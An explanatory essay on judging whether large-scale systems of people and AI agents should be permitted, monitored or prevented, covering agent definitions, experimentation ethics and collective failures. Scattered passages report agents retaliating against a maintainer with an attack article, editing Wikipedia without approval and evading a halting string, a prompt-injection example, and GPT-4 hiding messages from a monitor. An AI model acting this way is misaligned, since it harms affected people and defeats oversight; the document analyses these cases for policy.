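# Which large-scale systems of people and AI agents should be permitted, monitored or prevented

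## What is a large-scale human-agent system, and why is it hard to judge before release?

An AI agent is software that runs on an AI model, pursues a goal over several steps, and acts on other systems or on people with limited supervision. A chatbot can draft an e-mail for its user to send, while an agent with access to the mailbox can also send it, read the reply and answer. A human-agent system is a population of people and AI agents whose actions affect one another, for example in a market, on a website or on a road network. Companies, governments and the communities that run websites now have to decide whether to allow such systems, often before release, which is when an agent can first act on people or systems outside its developer's test environment.

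### What makes software an agent

Computer scientists have used the word "agent" since the 1970s without agreeing on what it covers. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) compare current definitions from two AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic defines an agent as a language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce text) that directs its own processes and use of tools. Lassiter and Bent treat being an agent as a matter of degree, as do Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) in *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*. For Toner and colleagues, a system is more of an agent the more complex its goals and surroundings are, the more it plans for itself, and the more it acts directly instead of advising a person.

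Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models, counts as an agent any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. This covers much simpler products than OpenAI's definition would. Anyone who drafts a law about "agents" faces the same choice of definition, which affects what products the law covers.

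Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models, offer a finer scale in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*. Its five levels rank systems by how much the model's output determines which steps a program takes. The table illustrates each level with a shop's refund desk.

| Level | What the model's output determines | What people still determine | At the refund desk |
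|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's steps | Every step and its timing | The model summarises a complaint, and a clerk reads the summary and acts |
| Router | Which ready-made path the program takes | What each path does | The model sends the complaint to billing or to returns |
| Tool call | Which function runs, and with what inputs | Which functions exist, and when the program calls on one | The model selects "refund" and fills in the order number and the sum |
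| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, in what order, and when to stop | Which functions exist | The agent checks the parcel's tracking, writes to the customer, pays the refund and closes the case |
| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which the system writes and runs | At most the general task | The agent writes and runs a program that files claims on the courier's website, a function no developer provided |

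Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* (2025), a slightly earlier version for general readers, differs at the top level, where the developer still defines the system's broad functions. In the later paper, the system alone has control at this level, and Mitchell and colleagues want nobody to build such systems.

The levels describe how one program works but not what it can access. A multi-step agent that searches for recipes has the same rank as one that can empty a bank account. Toner and colleagues also point out that an agent with only internet access can still hire people and order physical goods, so lacking a robot body is not much of a safeguard. The scale also ranks each agent separately, so it doesn't account for how many there are.

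### What scale adds

In *Human-machine social systems*, Tsvetkova, Yasseri and colleagues (2024) call for a "new sociology of humans and machines" because, they argue, nobody can deduce what a mixed population will do from the behaviour of the people or the machines alone. Machines act differently from people, which changes the outcome even when nobody knows that machines are present. People also treat machines differently, cooperating less with a bot when they know it is one. Machines interact with one another too, and just suspecting that machines are present can change how people behave.

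Three cases illustrate the range of these systems. The first is high-frequency trading, in which algorithms trade in large volumes to profit from mispricings before they disappear. These algorithms appeared in the mid-1990s and now dominate stock, currency and commodity markets. A firm can test its own algorithm, but it does not control its competitors'. Most of the algorithms react alike to the same public news, so their trades move together. In 2010 they amplified a sudden crash that they had not caused.

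Wikipedia's bots correct errors, sort articles and flag vandalism. They are far fewer than the human editors but make a disproportionately large share of the edits. Two bots sometimes undo each other's work for long periods. Many volunteers own bots, but the community approves, registers and labels each one, so it knows what is running and can stop it.

Assistants that buy and negotiate are newer. In 2024 Toner and colleagues described early products that ordered food or e-mailed a seller about a classified advertisement, and they imagined a later system that would run a company and negotiate with its suppliers. Hugging Face gives a simpler example of a system that monitors a refrigerator and, without the owner's knowledge, buys whatever is running out. If the grocer also uses an assistant, two agents with different owners may agree on the price.

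Most trading scripts and Wikipedia bots follow fairly simple rules and are not AI agents in the strict sense. But they are useful evidence because they have operated alongside people for decades and researchers have records of what happened.

"Large-scale" refers here to four features that a test of a single agent lacks, not to a fixed number of people or agents. The system has many agents, whose small effects can add up or trigger one another. It also has many owners, so no one party can see or stop the whole system. It affects people who don't use it, and its agents act faster than people can review their actions.

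An affected non-user is a person affected by an AI agent that they neither use nor agreed to. Scott Shambaugh, who volunteers for the widely used Python charting library Matplotlib, became one in February 2026. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he recounts how he rejected a code contribution from an agent whose owner was unknown at the time, and how the agent then published an article attacking him. He could not establish whether a person had ordered the article. About a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent.

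Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that human reviewers may not act fast enough to correct a machine's error. Even slower agents can take more steps than their supervisors can check. In Anthropic's data, humans were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by the agent) on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests this may be because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, or because complex tasks tend to come from experienced users, who give agents more autonomy.

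### Known odds, unknown odds and unknown outcomes

Judging a system before release means assessing effects that have not yet happened. How far anyone can do this depends on the kind of gap in their knowledge.

With *risk*, people know the possible outcomes and the odds. Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 99 times in 100, a case takes 20 steps, and errors occur independently. The agent then completes about 82% of its cases without error (0.99²⁰). A shop with 1,000 cases a day can expect about 180 faulty ones, and it can work out whether the clerks who catch them cost more than the agent saves. This calculation holds only while future cases resemble the test cases.

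With *uncertainty*, people can name the outcome but cannot put reliable odds on it. A stranger might send the refund desk a complaint with a hidden instruction to forward other customers' addresses. Mitchell and colleagues list such "hijacking" among the dangers of agents. How often it will succeed depends on how many people try it and how they adapt to each new defence, and past frequencies are a poor guide to either. The shop can still guard against it, for instance by denying the agent access to the addresses.

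*Ignorance* means that nobody has listed the outcome as a possibility, so examples can only be identified in hindsight. Wikipedia's rules for bots dealt mainly with accounts that edit very fast or in bulk. In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist, which ran on Anthropic's model Claude, edited at a human pace without approval. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that it had chosen the articles itself. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* recounts that, after editors blocked the agent, it posted a formal complaint about a human editor's conduct and then published its version of the dispute elsewhere. Some editors wondered whether a person was playing a joke on them, but the bot rules had no provision for this behavior in either case. The next such complaint will be a case of uncertainty rather than ignorance, because it is now known to be possible.

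*An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) contrasts new technology with medical trials. Doctors running a trial usually know at least the possible effects, even where the probabilities are unreliable, whereas some effects of a new technology are unknown. Listing more scenarios does not necessarily help. Van de Poel gives the example of the "grey goo" scenario, in which tiny self-copying robots consume all matter on Earth. It drew attention away from more likely problems with nanotechnology, and even the scenario's inventor later admitted it was improbable.

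### The control dilemma

More experience would fill many of these gaps, but waiting for it leads to the control dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

Agents fit the first half of it well. Anthropic examined a sample of 998,481 tool calls and found signs of a human in the loop in 73% of them and an apparently irreversible action in 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls. These averages are reassuring, but nearly half the calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic's own model classified them. The company also saw each call without the sequence it belonged to, so a regulator can learn little from such data about agents that bargain with one another. Even a basic census is missing. *The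 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used products, but lists who develops the most influential agents and in which fields people use them as questions without clear answers.

There are also early signs of the second half. People with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners, so they have not simply stopped paying attention. Still, a firm that has organized its work around unattended agents would find it costly to bring back approval of every step.

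Software is partly an exception, because a developer can alter a program overnight and nobody can do that with a motorway. But the person who wants the change may not be able to make it. Wikipedia's editors once halted an AI agent called TomWikiAssist by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety feature in Claude. The second time they tried this, the string had no effect, and an editor found evidence that the agent's operator had changed its code in between. The editors could still block the account, but they had no control over the agent itself.

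Van de Poel describes two responses to the dilemma. One is to predict problems better, so that designers can remove them early. He thinks this is worthwhile but still expects surprises. The other is to introduce the technology gradually, monitor what happens and correct it along the way. Gradual introduction suits agents in many respects, but a trial with a hundred agents may never produce an effect that requires a hundred thousand.

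### What a judgement can say, and about what

A yes or no is too crude for decisions under these conditions. Five verdicts are possible:

- Prevent: nobody may release the system, whatever safeguards the developer offers.
- Delay: nobody may release it yet, and the decision-maker states what evidence or event would reopen the question.
- Permit on conditions: release may go ahead as long as the developer or operator meets set requirements, such as a spending limit or a named owner.
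- Permit and monitor: release needs no special safeguards, but someone records the effects and has the power to step in.
- Permit freely: only the laws that apply to everyone apply.

Wikipedia permits ordinary bots under certain conditions. Matplotlib's policy that new code must have a human in the loop is also a conditional permission, although a community of volunteers set the condition without any public authority taking part.

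People who argue about "AI agents" often mean different things by the term, so a verdict also has to specify whether it covers the model, the agent product that a company or hobbyist makes from it, or all the agents at work in one place. Toner and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus "scaffolding", ordinary software that gives the model instructions and turns its output into actions such as clicking a link or running code. The same model can therefore be part of a harmless product and a dangerous one. Shambaugh claims that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write an attack like the one on him if a user asked through their own websites, whereas the agent, which ran on the agent software OpenClaw, wrote and published it. His comparison is only suggestive, because the agent may have run on a different model.

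The verdict on a product can change again when a whole population uses it. Suppose a shopping assistant orders a product the moment its price falls. One copy does no harm, and a regulator might permit it without conditions. If most households in a country run the same assistant, every price cut could set off a rush of identical orders, and the regulator might want monitoring or a limit on how fast the assistants can buy. Tsvetkova and colleagues ask policymakers to consider how diverse a population of machines is, because machines with the same information, speed and objectives can fail together. Diversity can also make a population safer than its individual members. When one of Wikipedia's main anti-vandalism bots went out of service, other bots and human editors still dealt with the vandalism, but more slowly.

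Who has to act on a verdict also depends on what is being judged. A verdict on a model binds its developer, and one on a product binds whoever sells or runs it. A population has no single owner, so the party best able to act may be whoever runs the place where the agents interact. For example, in some recent efforts to slow down trading, the market processes orders in batches at intervals, which removes much of the advantage of speed without anyone having to inspect the trading algorithms.

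## Does releasing AI agents into society count as an uncontrolled experiment?

AI agents are so new that companies and regulators learn many of their effects only after release. Engineers, philosophers and critics of the AI industry describe this as an experiment on society. The description matters in practice because most countries regulate experiments on people far more strictly than the sale of software. Whether it is accurate depends on how "experiment" and "control" are defined, and on which release is being described.

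### Where the idea comes from

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They argued that engineers can't foresee everything a product will do once people use it, and they wanted the people exposed to it to give informed consent. Peterson (2017), in *What is the Point of Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?*, traces their idea back to the 1970s. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar case in their 1994 article "Society as a laboratory", which discussed "real-world experiments" and focused mainly on risks that nobody can predict.

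In a 2007 report for the European Commission, an expert group argued that modern societies are unavoidably experimental but that officials rarely admit it. The group wrote that if governments and companies routinely enrol citizens in "experiments which are not called by name", this raises serious ethical questions.

Van de Poel also finds two older meanings of "social experiment". The sociologist Albion Small said in 1921 that laboratory scientists arrange their own experiments, while sociologists mostly have theirs "arranged for" them. For Small, any large change in a city or a law could be an experiment if someone studied the result. A later American tradition was stricter. In the income maintenance experiments of 1968 to 1982, researchers tested policies with control groups wherever they could. People who call a product release an experiment usually mean it in Small's sense, while people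 who disagree usually have something like the income experiments in mind.

The best-known use of the word "experiment" for AI is in "Pause Giant AI Experiments", an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. The letter called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest, for at least six months. The "experiments" in the title are therefore mainly training runs, which take place inside a company. The letter also criticised a race to deploy systems that nobody could reliably control, but its central demand was about building models, so it gives less support than its title suggests to the claim that releasing agents is an uncontrolled experiment.

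In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, an essay in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, Tilburg University professor Linnet Taylor argues that releasing generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) is itself an experiment. She calls the technology "unregulated experimentation-as-innovation". She argues that software companies got people used to products in "continual beta", which are never finished and which companies improve by watching their users. Her examples of unforeseen damage are students who cheat with ChatGPT and lawyers who file briefs citing invented cases. The first example is weak because cheating was easy to foresee. Her stronger point is that an ordinary experiment affects an identifiable group, whereas companies have built generative AI into so many applications that people can hardly avoid it.

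### The argument step by step

Van de Poel's version is the most careful, and has three steps:

1. People have little operating experience with the technology, so they cannot easily judge its benefits and risks from experience.
2. Laboratory tests, simulations and forecasts reduce the uncertainty, but some social effects will probably surprise everyone once the technology is in use.
3. Whoever introduces the technology is therefore conducting a de facto social experiment, even if nobody planned one.

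The first step holds for most agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* covers 30 products, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. But experience builds up at very different speeds. After a month, the owner of a refund agent that handles 1,000 cases a day has a record of 30,000 cases to check. Markets in which most buyers and sellers use agents have no such record, because few exist yet.

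The second step requires distinguishing effects of an agent that no test could have revealed from effects that are unknown because the developer didn't run the test. Suppose a booking agent buys two tickets whenever a payment page loads slowly. A week of testing would have caught this, and a company that skips that week is careless. Van de Poel does not want the word "experiment" to excuse such a company. One of his sixteen conditions for an acceptable social experiment is that people have first used all other reasonable means of learning about the risks.

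The third step calls the situation described in the first two an experiment. It adds no new facts about the technology, so a critic can accept the first two steps and still reject the label. Van de Poel uses the label because he wants to turn accidental experiments into deliberate ones, in which someone monitors the effects, limits the harm and learns from the errors.

### Is it really an experiment?

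Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argues that releasing a new technology into society is not an experiment, at least in the scientific sense. Scientists choose the system they will study, keep it the same throughout the experiment, and control the conditions around it. They can do so because they stand outside the system. A new technology usually works only together with laws, organisations and people, and nobody stands outside all of those. Kroes gives the example of an electricity grid, whose operators may go on strike or depart from the protocol for moral reasons. People inside the system also redesign parts of it while it is running. The operator of the Wikipedia agent TomWikiAssist apparently did this by changing the agent's code after editors found a way to halt it.

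Van de Poel concedes most of this, agreeing that a social experiment has no clearly identifiable, scientifically trained experimenter and that society learns from it by trial and error rather than by testing a hypothesis. Kroes himself mentions a looser notion that may suit new technologies better, Christopher Ansell's "design experiment", in which practitioners repeatedly adjust what they do in response to the results. But Kroes doubts that even this is an experiment, because each adjustment changes the thing under study, so it becomes unclear what anyone has learned and what it applies to. Agents make this problem worse, because if a developer replaces the underlying model every few months, complaints users sent in spring may be about a program that no longer exists by autumn.

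I think Kroes is right about the scientific meaning of "experiment", but this should not reassure anyone about agents. The features he finds missing are what make a scientific experiment informative and let people end it. A release without them still exposes people to unknown effects.

Another objection is that every new product would be an experiment, from a kettle to a railway. Van de Poel replies that technologies can be more or less experimental. He says Google Glass, the camera-equipped spectacles that Google sold in the 2010s, was surely experimental, but a new bridge of a known design is not. He admits that the line is hard to draw, since how much experience people need depends on the effect they are worried about. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects after more than fifty years of operation, but fifty years is very little experience for judging the storage of its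 waste, which has to stay safe for up to 10,000 years.

This answer works, but it also weakens a common argument for strict ethical controls. *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics*, a textbook chapter, describes many products as human experiments "to some degree" and infers that engineering needs strict ethical controls if medicine does. But if some products are more experimental than others, the strictness of the controls should presumably vary too.

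The comparison with medicine has other limits. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2016), the philosopher John Danaher asks why nobody made Apple put the iPhone through the decade of trials that a new cancer drug would face. One reason is that such trials would have missed much of what mattered. A drug acts mostly on the patient who takes it, so researchers can learn a lot about it from a few thousand patients. But many effects of smartphones appeared only when nearly everyone had one.

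### Does the label add anything?

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, makes the most basic objection in his 2013 article "New Technologies Should not be Treated as Social Experiments". Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), summarises the objection as a worry about changing the subject. Van de Poel would replace the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with another, which *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, a textbook chapter summary from Oxford University Press, gives as "Is technology X an ethically acceptable social experiment?" The hope is that this question will be easier to answer. In a 2017 article, Peterson criticised three possible motives for thinking this way.

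The new question at least draws attention to how a technology enters society. Suppose an agent negotiates rents on behalf of tenants. A trial with 200 tenants in one city, which the city can end at any time, may be acceptable even if releasing the agent nationwide all at once is not. Asking only whether the agent is acceptable misses this difference.

A defender of Peterson could reply that a competent risk assessor already distinguishes the trial from the nationwide release without any talk of experiments. That seems correct to me. The label is not logically necessary, because a good assessment of how, where and for how long people will use a product would cover the same ground. The two approaches differ when there are no reliable odds. An assessor who weighs benefits against risks needs some estimate of both, whereas Van de Poel deliberately leaves such a balance out of his conditions.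 He asks only whether people can reasonably expect some social benefit, then relies on monitoring, small steps and the ability to stop. Nobody knows how well this works as public policy because, according to the textbook chapter, no institution has formally tested it, though the United States did have an official system for assessing technologies before their introduction from 1972 to 1995.

Calling the release of AI agents an experiment is fair if it means that society will learn of important effects only by living through them, but misleading if it suggests that someone designed the release to discover those effects.

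### Three meanings of "controlled"

"Uncontrolled" is just as ambiguous. It can mean that there is no comparison group, that the effects can spread without limit, or that nobody can stop what is happening. A release may be controlled in one sense but not in the others.

**A comparison group** consists of similar people who do not get the product, so that researchers can tell its effects from changes that would have happened anyway. Technology companies often run such comparisons, called A/B tests, by showing one version of a product to some users and another version to the rest, sometimes with millions of people. Companies use these tests to answer their own questions, such as which version people use more. People who are affected by the product but don't use it are normally in neither group.

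They can also mislead when the product changes conditions for both groups. Suppose every household in a town pays €100 for its weekly shopping, and a company gives half of them an agent that hunts for discounts. The shops respond by raising their ordinary prices, so the same shopping now costs €106. The agent finds €4 of discounts, so households with it pay €102 while the others pay €106. The company's comparison shows a saving of €4 a week, even though every household pays more than before. Researchers could see this only by comparing the town with one that has no agents, and no such town exists when a product is released everywhere on the same day.

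**Containment** means limiting who and what an agent's actions can reach. The best public evidence on this comes from the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, which searched company documents, websites and demonstrations for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used, general-purpose agents. It found evidence of sandboxing, which means running a program in an isolated part of a computer, for only nine. A sandbox protects files and networks, but it does little to protect the recipient of an e-mail the agent is allowed to send.

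The answer depends largely on what the agent is for. The agents that business customers build with HubSpot's Breeze work mainly on internal databases and company tools, which limits outside effects even without a special safeguard. Perplexity's browser, Comet, works on the open web and carries out a task without further approval once the user has started it. The researchers found no sandboxing or published safety evaluation for Comet.

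Outsiders also have trouble noticing when they are dealing with an agent. For 21 of the 30 products, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with AI. Six products identify themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. People who don't know an agent was involved can't report what it did, so its effects may spread without anyone connecting them to its release.

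**The ability to stop** or pause an agent is documented for 20 of the 30 products, mostly as a way for users to stop their own agents. Four others have no documented way to do so, although they act autonomously, and on some business platforms the customer can only stop all agents at once or withdraw them. Stopping a release means stopping everyone's agents. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can do that by shutting down the service. It is much harder where others can copy the software, and for seven of the 30 products the developer has published the code of the agent framework.

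Kroes also warns that an unexpected event can disable the controls people planned to use to stop an experiment, as happened in the safety test that led to the Chernobyl disaster, and that stopping does not necessarily restore the earlier state. For example, a shop that closed because agents sent its customers elsewhere will not reopen when the agents are gone.

By these standards, a typical agent release has no comparison group for its effects on society, some containment if the agent works inside one organisation, and a stop button for the individual user. Outsiders can rarely check even this. Twenty-five of the 30 products in the Index disclose no internal safety results, and for 23 the researchers found no information about third-party testing. Only four have a published safety report on the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Companies that mention outside tests may say little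 about them. HubSpot, for example, reports that a security firm tried to break into Breeze but gives neither the method nor the results.

These numbers measure disclosure, and a company may have tested its product thoroughly without telling anyone. The researchers did not test the agents and used only information that was public on 31 December 2025. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. An unpublished test is not much more useful to outsiders than no test, since they can't learn from it or challenge it.

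### Two deliberate studies and their commercial twins

Two studies that caused public anger show how little the treatment of an experiment depends on what it does to people.

The first was by Facebook, which changed what 689,003 of its users saw in their news feeds for one week in January 2012. Some saw fewer cheerful posts from friends and others saw fewer gloomy ones, and researchers compared what these people then wrote with the posts of a control group. According to the paper, published in 2014, people who had seen fewer cheerful posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand. The finding suggested that moods can spread through a social network, but the effect was so small that only a very large study could have detected it.

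The users did not know about the study. According to Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, Facebook did not seek ethics review. Its collaborators at Cornell University did ask their ethics board, which decided that no review was necessary because Facebook had collected the data independently and the Cornell researchers were only working with existing data. Mollen doesn't accuse them of planning it this way, but points out that others could. People later disputed whether accepting Facebook's terms of service amounted to informed consent, according to *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments*.

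Yet the study was controlled in all three senses. It had a comparison group, it lasted a week and involved a limited set of users, and Facebook could have restored the normal feed at any moment. People were angry because nobody had asked their permission, and better control would not have addressed that complaint. A release can therefore be well controlled and still be wrong.

In the second study, which involved AI directly, researchers at the University of Zurich ran accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over about four months from November 2024, the accounts posted more than 1,000 comments written by language models. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used a model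 to estimate the other person's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, so that they could tailor the argument to that person. The researchers said they had checked each comment before it was posted.

The researchers told the forum's moderators only afterwards, although the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. In this case an ethics committee had seen the plan in advance, but that did not prevent the breach. According to the university, the committee advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. After the moderators made the study public in April 2025, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

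A company that does the same things as a business generally doesn't have to submit its plan to an ethics board. A social network could conclude that gloomy posts drive people away and show everyone fewer of them. A start-up could sell an agent that joins online discussions, works out who it is dealing with and argues for whatever its customer wants. Consumer law, data protection law and the forum's rules may still apply. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh didn't go through any review either.

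Mollen looks for a reason to treat corporate tests and academic research differently. Corporate tests are not always safer, since a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed a pedestrian. Both kinds of research take place in the same streets and on the same websites, and both can have commercial or social goals. Scientists may have a special duty to the public in return for public money and trust, but Mollen admits that this part of his argument is inconclusive. He still wants similar ethical demands on both. He acknowledges that equal treatment could also mean loosening the rules for universities, and argues against this only briefly. In his later dissertation, *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) warns that the existing rules for scientists can't simply carry over to research in public spaces, where researchers often cannot identify everyone they affect.

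The present arrangement may also discourage companies from learning whether their choices work. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) describes a chief executive who could send half the staff one letter and half another to see which works better. Many managers avoid this because they fear employees will be outraged at being experimented on. Instead, they send everyone the letter they like best, without testing it. Nobody complains, and nobody finds out whether it was a good choice. If people object to a release as an "experiment" only when the company measures the results, a company that releases an agent worldwide without collecting any data will face less criticism than one that carefully compares two towns.

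### Which releases fit the description?

The table applies these distinctions to five kinds of release. The judgements are mine and assume that the operator does what the first column describes.

| Release | How experimental is it? | What control is there? | Is it an uncontrolled experiment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent updates a company's own customer records, and staff approve each change | Slightly, and less so every month | Effects stay mostly inside the company, which can switch the agent off | No |
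| A city lets 200 tenants use a rent-negotiating agent and follows 200 similar tenants elsewhere | Clearly | Comparison group, limited reach, and a city that can end the trial | No, it is a controlled experiment |
| A browser agent shops and books for its user without asking again | Clearly | The developer can shut down the service, but sellers and websites feel the effects and nobody measures them | Partly |
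| Most households in a country get the same buying agent within a few months | Strongly | No unaffected group remains, and shutting the service down would disrupt the market | Yes, in most respects |
| Anyone can download an agent that publishes and argues online without saying that it is AI | Strongly | No comparison group, no limit on reach, and no party that can stop every copy | Yes, in all three senses |

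Agent releases like those in the last two rows, where many copies act on people who never chose them, can fairly be called uncontrolled experiments on society. But most of the 30 products in the Index probably belong near the first or third row, so not every agent release is one.

A product can move between rows. Months of recorded use make it less experimental, if someone examines the record. A more capable model, a new permission such as access to payments, or growth from a thousand users to ten million can make it more experimental again, because much of the earlier experience then comes from a different system.

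## What do populations of agents and people do that tests of one agent miss?

Developers usually test an agent on its own by giving it a task and counting its errors. Such a test can't reveal collective effects, outcomes that arise only when many agents and people interact. These effects are well documented for the simple programs that trade shares and set prices. The evidence on agents built on language models is newer and comes mostly from simulations, but since July 2026 it has also included a serious attack on a real company.

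### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts the failures of agent populations by what the agents are trying to achieve. In *miscoordination*, agents share a goal but choose actions that don't fit together. In *conflict*, agents with different goals reach a result that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. In *collusion*, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, for example when sellers keep prices high together.

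In a driving experiment, researchers trained one language model on the American rule that drivers move right to let an ambulance through, and another on the Indian rule that they move left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Either model might have passed a driving test in its own country. Because the researchers deliberately chose conflicting rules, the result shows that competent agents can fail together but doesn't measure how often they will.

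Conflict can also arise among agents that serve their owners well. Suppose booking agents learn to reserve three restaurants for the same evening and cancel two at the last minute. This gives each owner a good choice of tables. But once most diners have such an agent, restaurants appear fully booked until the late cancellations leave them half empty each night.

Hammond and colleagues also describe seven conditions that make these failures more likely:

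- Agents have different information.
- Networks pass errors from one agent to the next.
- Competition rewards undesirable behaviour.
- Agents keep adapting to one another.
- Agents cannot make promises that others can rely on.
- A group can do things that none of its members can do.
- Attackers can exploit the connections between agents.

These are possibilities. The report does not estimate how common they will be, and it deliberately leaves out most of the benefits.

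### Feedback between agents

Feedback occurs when one agent's output becomes another's input and eventually comes back to the first. In 2011 two simple pricing bots on Amazon reacted to each other's prices until both listed a biology textbook at about $24 million.

Two pricing bots that follow simple rules can keep driving each other's prices up. Suppose one bot always charges 25% more than its competitor, while the other always charges 1% less. Each round then multiplies the price by about 1.24, so a $50 book costs about $420 after ten rounds and more than $24 million after 62. A developer who tests the first bot against a competitor whose price stays at $50 will see it charge $62.50 and stop there, which looks sensible.

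The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-known case in a large market. Staff of two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published their findings that September. Traders were already nervous on the afternoon of the crash when a large investor used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The algorithm was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

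High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and then sold them on, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up with only about 200 more. This rapid trading raised the volume, so the selling algorithm sold faster, although few other investors were buying. The fall spread to individual shares, some of which sold for a cent. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading was enough for prices there to start recovering.

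This account may be incomplete, because in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the same market that day by placing large orders he intended to cancel. But the selling algorithm followed its instructions throughout, and testing it in a calm market would not have revealed the danger.

Some loops of this kind are harmless. In *Even good bots fight* (2017), Milena Tsvetkova and three colleagues examined ten years of Wikipedia edits in 13 languages. On the English site, bots undid other bots' edits an average of 105 times each, compared with 3 times for human editors undoing one another. Tsvetkova's team interpreted this as conflict. Stuart Geiger and Aaron Halfaker re-examined the edits the same year and concluded that most were routine maintenance, such as one bot updating a link that another had set correctly years earlier. To tell whether anything has gone wrong,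 someone therefore has to examine what the agents changed as well as count how often they reverse one another.

### Shared models and shared errors

Copying software costs almost nothing, so one model can run as millions of agents. If these agents make the same mistake at the same time, even a low error rate can cause serious problems.

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent to pay their invoices, and each agent pays a fraudulent invoice on 1% of days. If the errors are independent, about 10 firms lose money on a typical day and rarely more than 20. Banks and insurers can plan for that. Now suppose all the agents run on the same model and the same trick fools them all. On 99 days out of 100 no firm loses money, and on the remaining day all 1,000 do.

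In both cases, the average is 10 firms a day and a test of one agent gives an error rate of 1%. But the second population could leave banks with a thousand claims in one day. Testers can detect this difference only by checking whether the agents fail on the same inputs.

### Collusion without an agreement

A trial of a pricing algorithm at one German petrol station would have missed an effect that appeared only when a competitor adopted one too. From 2017, many German stations began using algorithms to set prices automatically. In a 2020 working paper, Stephanie Assad and colleagues estimated that this raised margins by 9% at stations with competitors nearby. In places with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted an algorithm but rose by 28% when both did.

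The economists had to infer from changes in pricing patterns which stations used the algorithms, so the figures are less certain than they look. But laboratory results are consistent with the economists' findings. Tsvetkova and colleagues cite simulations in which learning algorithms settled on high prices without communicating, and experiments in which algorithms colluded more than people do in small markets.

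It may be unclear whether anyone has broken a rule. *A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) distinguishes between machine behaviour that departs from what people expect and machine behaviour that breaks a regulation or a criminal law. Two agents that distort prices might do only the first. The argument is theoretical, but it explains why a population can harm customers even when each agent passes a legal check.

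Reading the agents' messages may not reveal collusion either. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which one language model had to pass a hidden message to another while a third model monitored the exchange. GPT-4 succeeded undetected 26% of the time, compared with 18% for the older GPT-3.5. The researchers assigned this task, so the experiment shows an ability rather than a tendency to use it.

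### Messages that spread, and people who adapt

Agents that read one another's messages can pass on false claims or harmful instructions. How far a message spreads depends on how often each agent accepts it and how many others each agent contacts. Suppose an agent accepts a false message 30% of the time and then sends it to three others. Each agent that accepts the message leads an average of 0.9 others to accept it, and the message dies out after reaching about ten agents. If the same agents each have four contacts instead, the average is 1.2, and the message can keep spreading until few new agents are left.

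People also change their behaviour in response to machines. Tsvetkova and colleagues describe an online cryptocurrency market where human traders rushed to buy after a bot had bought. In online auctions, some people use "sniping" software that bids at the last moment. Newcomers who lose to it become less likely to take part in another auction, and the software saves its users little or nothing. A developer who tested the software by counting auctions won would miss both effects.

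Owners may then change their agents' instructions in response to how other people behave. Suppose a landlord would accept €1,000 a month for a flat, and tenants' agents always ask for 10% off. The landlord's agent learns to advertise the flat for €1,110, so tenants tell their agents to ask for 20% off, and the advertised price rises to €1,250. Tenants with an agent still pay about €1,000, but someone who doesn't know to ask for a discount pays €250 a month more.

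### When mixing machines with people helps

The same review also reports benefits. In experiments, algorithmic traders made human traders act more rationally and reduced price bubbles. In a game where each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours, a few bots that occasionally acted at random helped groups reach a solution sooner. The bots helped even when the players knew that some of their neighbours were bots.

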